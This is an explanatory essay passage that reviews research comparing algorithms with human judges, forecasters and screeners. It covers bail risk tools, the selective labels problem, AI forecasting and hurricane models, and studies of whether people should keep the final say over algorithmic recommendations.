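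The rankings are more informative. For two sets of cases, Lin and colleagues could add ten more facts, including details about work and drug use. In one set, only 9% of people returned to prison. When participants saw the longer descriptions and received no feedback, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, a widely used risk questionnaire, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own regression. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but did little for the participants, who had done roughly as well as the regression with short descriptions.

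This fits Dawes's view that people are poor at combining facts. Scientific American reported that the earlier study's researchers contested the new results, though both sides accepted that neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction. None of the participants were judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that laboratory descriptions contain only relevant, consistent facts, whereas a judge reads victim statements and watches the defendant's demeanour. Some of that is private information and some is noise, and a laboratory study can't show which matters more in court.

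### World events and hurricanes in 2026

Until recently, forecasting public events was a clear exception to the rule that formulas predict better than people. There was no fixed list of facts to add up, so a good forecaster had to read widely and decide what was relevant. Language models can now do much of this too. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

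In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the bot team by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The best ten bots together were level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind.

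Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, but its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, saying that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and concedes that its sample is small. The Metaculus comparison does not rely on old human forecasts, and it supports parity for the best systems on short-term questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A school faces a similar causal question when it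 asks what tutoring would change.

An algorithm predicts hurricanes better than human forecasters on some measures. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. The center's forecasters had help, since they can consult the models before issuing their own forecast.

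The center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth every six hours, but an official who has to order an evacuation needs a forecast that changes only when the evidence does. Steadiness is an omitted payoff because average error doesn't measure it. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii that month, DeepMind had the smaller average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

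### Limits to predicting a life

Weather models learn from decades of measurements of one physical system, and forecasters can eventually check each prediction against the storm's actual path. A court or an employer has a few dozen facts about a person, and the outcome may depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a new job or a bereavement. Better hurricane models are therefore weak evidence that more computing power will improve predictions in bail or hiring.

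The most direct test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. It used a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The organisers gave 160 teams these data and some of the outcomes at age 15, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

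The organisers scored each entry by R², the share of variation that it explained in families the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did nearly as well using four variables, three about the mother and one that was usually an earlier measure of the outcome. The thousands of additional variables available to the machine learning models added little accuracy.

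More data might improve predictions, but probably only up to a point. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a model has too few cases to find the true pattern, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited cases, because the variables leave out things that affect the outcome. Better surveys could reduce this error by measuring some of those things, but they can't record events that happen after the prediction is made.

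Risk tools in criminal justice seem to face a similar limit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries, in which the average AUC was 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending. Simulations comparing machine learning with older statistical methods for predicting crime have given mixed results.

A low ceiling on accuracy doesn't by itself refute premise 3, which only compares the algorithm with people. A dean once complained to Dawes that a formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the 84% of the variation the formula left unexplained could be predicted. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 is also worthwhile. If a department admits the top tenth of its applicants and scores follow a normal distribution,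 the ratings of those admitted will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the applicant mean with the committee and 0.70 with the formula (1.75 times the correlation in each case).

The department will still admit many people who do badly and reject many who would have done well. An applicant may find that tolerable when there are other departments to try. A man jailed because of a similar correlation has more reason to object, even if the judge would have predicted less accurately.

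## Testing an algorithm against judges in bail cases

A direct test of premise 3 requires knowing whether each defendant would return to court if released. Bail records contain this information only for defendants whom the judges being tested chose to release. When a judge jails a defendant, guards bring him to his hearing, so nobody learns whether he would have come back on his own.

This is the selective labels problem, and it arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes are recorded. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Hospitals have test results only for patients a doctor chose to test, and the untested patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, 2024). The same difficulty affects AI systems in general, because the data for evaluating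 a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025).

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Released defendants can show how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved only if the judge knew nothing useful beyond the record. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal history, so the algorithm gives them all the same score. Fifty come to the hearing with relatives who promise to get them to court, and 10% of these would miss their court date if released. The other fifty come alone, and 50% of them would miss it. The judge notices the relatives, releases the first fifty and jails the rest.

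The records now show 50 releases and 5 missed dates, a failure rate of 10%. A researcher who applies that rate to the jailed defendants will calculate that an algorithm could release all 100 with 10 missed dates, when the true number would be 30. The judge was right but looks needlessly harsh. The more private information judges have and use well, the more this method overstates the algorithm's performance.

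*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) tested five ways of handling the missing outcomes in 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to mid-2020. The recorded outcomes of jailed people are nearly useless for judging whether they would have appeared if released. Only 0.01% of those denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Among people who had not paid their bail in full, 99.3% appeared, mostly because they were in jail too.

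| Method | What it assumes about jailed defendants |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | Those who appeared would also have appeared if free |
| Count detention as a failure to appear | All of them would have missed court |
| Drop their cases | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Drop their cases and give more weight to released people who resemble them | Everyone had some chance of release, and the records include everything that influenced the judge |
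| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | People with similar records behave similarly |

Nobody can verify these assumptions. Steging and Zbiegień used each method to train three kinds of model, and found that the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Some of this variation comes from two extreme assumptions, that every jailed defendant would have come to court and that none would. But on cases with known outcomes, all fifteen combinations performed about equally badly, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Testing a model on such cases, as developers usually do, therefore gives them almost no help in choosing a method, though the choice affects defendants' scores.

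Weighting also requires judges to release some defendants of every type, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. If judges release a quarter of the defendants of some type, each one released can stand for four, but if they release none, there is nobody to weight. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model can only extrapolate to them from the behaviour of other defendants.

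De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest relying on experts where they nearly always agree. If the records suggest that experts have less than a 5% chance of making the choice that would reveal the outcome, the developer treats the experts' prediction as the outcome. They tried this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report for each of 47,305 children. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers could see whether a child went into care within two years only if the report was investigated. The method made little difference to accuracy on the real data, probably because workers were rarely that certain about dismissing a report.

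The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls, always correctly. A model trained only on investigated calls overestimated the risk of many dismissed calls, and tests on investigated calls did not reveal the error. Using the workers' judgement corrected it. However, the method assumes that experts agree because they know something, and if they agree because they share a prejudice, the model will learn that prejudice as if it were fact.

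### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges are more lenient than others, and if they hear comparable cases, the lenient judges' releases show what happens when defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed are released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this in a method called contraction, which starts with the people a lenient judge released and removes those with the highest risk scores.

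Suppose two judges each hear 100 comparable cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 fail to appear. Researchers use an algorithm trained on other cases to rank the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk, then count the failures that would have remained if the court had also jailed the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 5 of those 10 had failed to appear, 13 failures would remain among the 80 people still released, compared with the strict judge's 15.

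| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, with the algorithm jailing 10 more | 80 | 13 |

The strict judge jailed 10 more people than the lenient judge and had 3 fewer failures. The algorithm also jailed 10 more people and avoided 5 failures. Picking the 10 at random would have avoided 2 failures on average. Nobody had to estimate any outcomes, because the lenient judge had released all 90 people and the court knew what each of them did.

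The comparison depends on the two judges' cases being alike. If the strict judge works the night shift and sees more serious charges, the 15 failures may reflect harder cases. Contraction can show what would happen if an algorithm jailed some of the people a lenient judge released, but not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jail.

The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge's private information, because it starts from that judge's choices. Suppose 28 of each judge's 100 defendants would have missed court if released. Then the lenient judge was right to jail all 10 of the people he or she jailed, while the strict judge was right about only 13 of 20. The algorithm's total of 13 failures would be low in large part because of the lenient judge's skill, and the algorithm might do worse alone. Contraction is a fair test of the algorithm only if lenient and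 strict judges are about equally good at using what they see in court.

### Five years of bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied these ideas to 758,027 cases with a release decision, all from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. New York asked judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the main outcome is a missed court date. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so its best-known result is easy to misread.

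The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their predictions. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. The researchers trained it on some of the released defendants, tested it on others, and set aside 203,338 cases for a final check.

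New York suits the method because a rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts in the city's five county courthouses, and lawyers have little influence over who hears a case. Judges who work the same kind of shift in the same courtroom therefore see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. They started with the people whom the most lenient group had released and simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those the algorithm rated riskiest. When the algorithm matched the jailing rate of each stricter group, it would have prevented more missed court dates than the judges in that group did.

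The headline figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. It cut "crime" by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in "crime". If judges jail 264 of every 1,000 defendants, the second option would leave 153 in jail. A city could also choose some of each gain, but it could not have both in full.

Unlike contraction, this simulation sometimes releases people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes. They also checked how the results would change if those people were riskier than their records suggest. The contraction results are firmer evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do, while the exact size of the gains depends more on assumptions.

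Judges may also have had aims that the label leaves out, such as preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and that its gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the most obvious omitted aims don't explain the algorithm's advantage, but it can't rule out aims that the data don't record, such as keeping a parent at home with young children.

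The judges made their largest errors with very risky defendants. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and about 56% of those they released missed court. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the risk ranking, including many with low predicted risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict whom the judges would release, and following its predictions led to better outcomes than the judges' own decisions. This is probably partly because the judges' decisions were noisy, like those of the clinicians and admissions staff whom Dawes describes.

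### Testing judges one at a time

A strict judge may dislike missed court dates more than a lenient one does, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, which assumes that judges have the same priorities and equally good private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) drops these assumptions and tests New York's judges individually.

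The test checks for decisions that no risk threshold or private information could explain. Suppose a judge jails everyone whose risk, given all the judge knows, is above some level and releases everyone else. Then no group the judge released should miss court more often than any group the judge jailed would have. If the people released from the riskiest tenth of defendants miss court 45% of the time, and the people jailed from the safest tenth would have missed it at most 30% of the time, the judge has ranked them wrongly.

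Rambachan's method can calculate the 30% limit from lenient judges' cases. Suppose that in the safest tenth, lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those released miss court. Even if all 5 they jail would also have missed court, the total is at most 15. A strict judge with comparable cases releases 80 of 100, and 9 miss court. At most 6 (15 minus 9) of the 20 defendants this judge jailed would therefore have missed court, which is 30%.

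In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 between them. At least 20% of the judges, or 5 of them, made systematic mistakes, even if they were free to apply different standards by defendants' race and age. When standards could instead vary by race and by whether the charge was a felony, the figure was at least 32%. Both figures are cautious minimums, so they don't show that the other judges predict well.

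In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) also tested other outcomes. When they counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges made systematic mistakes. When they allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, violent re-arrests and other re-arrests separately, the minimum was again 20%. Concern about violence therefore does not explain all the mistakes.

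For every judge who failed the main test, the largest error involved the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants. These judges gave the record too little weight, treating very safe and very risky people as more alike than they were. For defendants in the middle, Rambachan and Ludwig found no judge whose decisions failed the test.

The test still assumes that judges' priorities, whatever they are, depend only on characteristics the test allows for, such as race and age, and that other facts affect only their predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could violate this assumption. A single parent with no childcare might be more likely to miss court, and a judge might also think it especially harmful to jail that parent. Releasing the parent would then look like a prediction mistake, even though the judge had predicted the risk correctly and accepted it.

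### Replacing judges in some cases or in all

Rambachan then asked what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made mistakes. The comparison combines the harm of missed court dates with the harm of jailing people who would have come to court. Because some outcomes are unknown, it uses the worst results consistent with the data.

Replacing these judges with the algorithm for only the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants was never worse than keeping the judges for every case, however the harm of an unnecessary detention was weighed against that of a missed court date. Under some weightings, it improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing the judges in every case was also better under most weightings. But when an unnecessary detention was counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, full replacement either brought no improvement or made the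 worst-case result up to 25% worse.

Under the threshold formula, those weightings mean jailing people whose risk exceeds a cutoff between 23% (0.3/1.3) and 44% (0.8/1.8), which is not an unusual range for a court. Within that range, the algorithm released about the same share of defendants as the judges did, so there was little to gain from being stricter or more lenient overall. The judges' private information about middling cases could therefore be worth more than the algorithm's consistency. Outside that range, some of the benefit of fully replacing judges may come from applying the policymaker's threshold instead of the judge's. A city could get some of that benefit by persuading judges to release more or fewer people, without letting an algorithm decide.

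Full replacement could also worsen the worst-case result for judges who had passed the test. The data therefore can't rule out that replacement would do harm, though they don't prove that it would. The results support automating the extreme cases more strongly than automating all of them. They are compatible with those of Kleinberg and colleagues, because an algorithm can beat judges on average and still do worse than a particular judge on a particular kind of case.

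### Why the gains may not reach a courtroom

All these gains come from simulations in which the researchers changed the decisions in old cases and calculated the results. Rambachan and Ludwig call full replacement a "thought exercise" because in practice judges would see the tool's recommendation and then decide for themselves. A tool can't deliver the simulated gains if judges ignore it, and a large randomised trial that Steging and Zbiegień cite found that giving judges PSA scores had little effect on detention.

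The simulations also simplify the decision. New York judges could release a defendant without conditions, set bail or refuse it, and a defendant given bail went free only if someone paid it. The studies reduce this to release or jail, so a judge who set bail at $2,000 in the mistaken belief that the family could afford it appears to have chosen jail. Rambachan and Ludwig found similar rates of mistakes in decisions about whether to set bail conditions, but an algorithm that replaced judges would still need rules for setting those conditions. Both studies also use data that end in 2013, and New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019.

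The tools that courts use differ from the New York research model, but their AUCs are not clearly lower. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues had an AUC of 0.707, and Rambachan's had about 0.69. Both are within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 in the 2021 review of pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, and slightly below the PSA's 0.713 for missed court dates in New Mexico. Another review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

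Such figures are only roughly comparable across places, partly because selective labels affect the AUC too. Researchers can usually calculate it only for defendants who were released, because the others had no chance to miss court or reoffend. If judges jail the people who are easiest to recognise as risky, the rest are harder to rank, and the same tool will have a lower AUC than it would in a more lenient court.

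A more practical difference is that tools like the PSA give coarse scores. Contraction requires a ranking fine enough to pick out the 10 riskiest of 90 people. On a six-point scale many people tie, and in New Mexico nearly 7% of cases had the top score for missed court dates. A court can't use that score to separate the riskiest 1% from others with the same score, and New York judges made some of their clearest mistakes with the riskiest 1%. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% apply only to the research model, so researchers would have to repeat the contraction test with PSA scores to find out whether the PSA would beat judges.

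### Creating the missing outcomes in hiring

Employers face the same problem as courts, since they never see how rejected applicants would have done. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment that dealt with this by interviewing some applicants whom human screeners would have rejected. A large company trained an algorithm to screen applicants for software engineering jobs. It then offered interviews to a random share of the applicants the algorithm favoured, without human screening. Those the screeners would have rejected were about 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured.

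This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the company tested the algorithm's choices on real applicants. But it covers only one employer and one kind of job, and most of the outcomes are interviewers' verdicts, which may differ from how well the applicants would do the work.

The study also offers a theory of how an algorithm can learn from biased people and become less biased than they are. If screeners always rejected applicants from little-known universities, the company would have no record of how those applicants perform. But screeners are inconsistent, so they let a few through, and the algorithm can learn from how those few perform. The theory predicts that this will usually reduce bias, but remove it completely only under extreme conditions.

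Contraction similarly relies on inconsistency between judges. If every judge in New York had released the same people, there would have been no lenient judges' cases to compare with the strict judges' cases. An employer can gather more evidence by spending some staff time interviewing a few more applicants, but a court can't easily jail or release people at random. Research on bail will therefore probably keep depending on disagreements between judges.

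## Whether a person should keep the final say

Premise 4 is that letting the algorithm decide works better than letting it advise. Most courts and agencies that use risk scores assume the opposite, and show the score to a person who can override it. They hope to combine the algorithm's consistency with the person's knowledge of the case. But giving a person the final say helps only if their use of information the algorithm lacks prevents more harm than their mistakes cause.

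### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation to jail or release the defendant. The tool recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants and jailed 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing.

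A judge may override a tool because they predict differently or prefer a different threshold for release. To isolate prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 people the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have done so, the judge's ranking led to 2 additional failures. A judge who ranks people as the algorithm does would match its failure rate in this comparison, however strict that judge is.

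Judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Judges who worked the same shifts saw similar defendants. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate among people below the cutoff against the failure rate of those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far.

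On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the uncertainty range is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

The average failure rates also suggest that the judges did worse than chance. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% failed. The researchers estimate that 14.7% would have failed if the court had released everyone, so the judges seem to have jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they let go. Releasing everyone would still have raised the total number of failures, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants. The results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, so a special concern about violence does not explain them.

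The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used the recorded facts in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used private information. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race. They more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. The weaker judges more often set money bail, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. They were also less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted failure.

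Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate barely changed after such cases.

Angelova and colleagues could not measure each judge's performance precisely, so some judges in their better group may only have matched the algorithm or done slightly worse. But judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are not just luck. Neither experience nor political affiliation predicted who would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

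These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Judges who question defendants and hear from both lawyers might do better, so the 90% figure may not apply to them.

### A randomised trial of showing the score

All of those judges could see the algorithm's recommendation, so the study can't show whether seeing it helps. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether it does. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court gave judges the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings. Judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the trial, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*.

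The trial also has a selective-labels problem. A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and nobody can observe what that person would have done. But because the court chose at random which cases came with the score, the share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, q, should be the same with and without it. Suppose judges correctly give signature bonds to 55% of all defendants without the score and to 57% with it. The false positives are then q − 55% and q − 57% of all defendants, so the score reduces false positives by 2 percentage points, whatever q is.

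In the real data, the score made no clear difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors. Judges agreed with the tool slightly more often when they saw its recommendation (76% of cases) than when they didn't (70%), according to counts in a longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% were given signature bonds when judges saw the PSA's output, compared with 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose judges saw it were arrested again, compared with 27% of the others, and there was no clear difference in missed court dates or days in jail. The researchers' best guesses are that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County and that bail changed the behaviour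 of only about 5% of defendants. If bail rarely changes what people do, even perfect predictions about who should pay it would prevent little crime, which would be a failure of premise 1 more than of premise 4.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if judges had followed the PSA's recommendation in every case. This would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' actual decisions did, without clearly reducing the number of people rearrested after release. Recommendations from Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts, were also harsher than the judges' decisions.

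This result need not contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues, because the two teams made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool at its own threshold, which would have meant cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more errors if its threshold is too low. The table gives an invented example with 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be arrested again if released.

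| | Given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The Dane County result also depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the judges were clearly better than the tool if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. At the lower ratios tested, the data could not show which was better.

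The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool and updated it with local cases. When Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model from the same facts, it lowered the failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points more than the city's tool did. The PSA was designed for use across the country and seems to have worked badly in Dane County. The judges there may also have been more skilled or better informed.

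The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they give a court good reason to test its own tool against its own judges before automating any decisions. Neither team let an algorithm decide real cases, so the argument for replacing judges in bail decisions still rests on estimates, such as the simulated gains in New York.

### Uneven overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Overrides can also widen gaps between groups. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on racial gaps in detention after courts introduced risk scores. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that the gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. A tool can therefore increase a disparity even if it makes the same recommendation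 for everyone with the same score.

Judges in Virginia use risk scores in sentencing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites Stevenson and Doleac's work there as further evidence that judges are often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Overrides are harder to interpret in sentencing than in bail because, as Angelova and colleagues note, a sentencing judge may properly consider more than risk. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that someone so young is less to blame. A racial gap among people with equal scores is harder to explain by a legitimate aim, although those people can still differ in ways the score leaves out.

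### Experiments on people working with AI

Outside the courts, hundreds of experiments have tested whether people do better with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine them, and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. They measured each effect as Hedges' g:

g = (average result of one group − average result of the other) / (standard deviation of results)

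A minor correction for small samples is left out here. Dividing by the standard deviation puts exam marks, error rates and completion times on one scale. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.53. If results follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

Premise 4 requires a harder comparison, between the combination and whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

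There are several reasons to be careful with the second figure. The experiments that tested AI alone may not be typical of the rest. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software would do better alone, whereas the researchers could pick the better performer afterwards. Picking the higher of two measured averages also tends to favour whichever was lucky in that experiment, so some of the shortfall may be due to chance.

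The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so it is indirect evidence about risk scores. An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), is more relevant because it covered mostly older kinds of AI, and about 85% of its 370 effects came from tasks in which people chose between set options. Combinations of people and AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was larger when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

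One experiment in that review used the same design for several tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but it helped people beat both baselines only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for rejecting its answers. If this is right, a human veto helps most where people would have outperformed the algorithm anyway and does the most harm where premise 3 is strongest.

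People might get better at using AI if they learned how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence that such feedback helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges rarely get this feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who later failed, including facts that the algorithm did not use, although judges would still learn nothing about the people they had wrongly jailed.

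### Whether oversight catches errors

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require.

Some of the policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. An agency can avoid such a rule by having an official approve every output with little review. Other policies rely on officials' discretion, but the research Green reviews suggests that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the tool and considers all the evidence. Green doubts that this works either. In experiments, explanations sometimes led people to trust a wrong recommendation more, and people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other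 considerations.

People can rely on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks like flying or diagnosis, where the right answer already exists when the decision is made, and aversion in predictions about what people will do later. Bail decisions depend on predictions of this kind, which fits the high rate of overrides in the mid-Atlantic city.

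Green's other objection is that oversight makes bad tools look safe. It reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker instead of the managers who bought the software. Green's example is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing if they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be reliable. Green concludes that if officials have to override a tool often, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

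This is a strong argument against treating a human signature as a safeguard, but Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. Green proposes that agencies justify in writing both the tool and any human oversight of it, with evidence that the oversight works, and win public approval before using either.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 since August 2016. For a while, a technical fault fed wrong information into the model, such as zeros from some database queries, so some families' scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

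Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigating. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A judge who decides from a short report has much less information to check the score against.

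The faulty scores were usually close to the correct ones, so the study did not test how people respond to gross errors. The researchers also judged the workers against the score the tool should have shown, not against what later happened to the child. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can catch a malfunction, but weak evidence that they can improve on a tool that works properly. An agency might reasonably want staff to watch for faults while discouraging them from overriding scores on instinct. Automatic checks on the data could also catch some of these faults.

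### Ways to divide the work

An agency can sort its cases and give each kind to whichever handles it better, a person or an algorithm, instead of giving every case to both. Suppose a clinic has 600 routine scans and 400 difficult ones. The algorithm reads 95% of the routine scans and 70% of the difficult ones correctly, while the doctors read 90% and 80% correctly. The algorithm alone would get 850 scans right, and the doctors alone would get 860. If the algorithm read the routine scans and the doctors read the difficult ones, the clinic would get 890 right.

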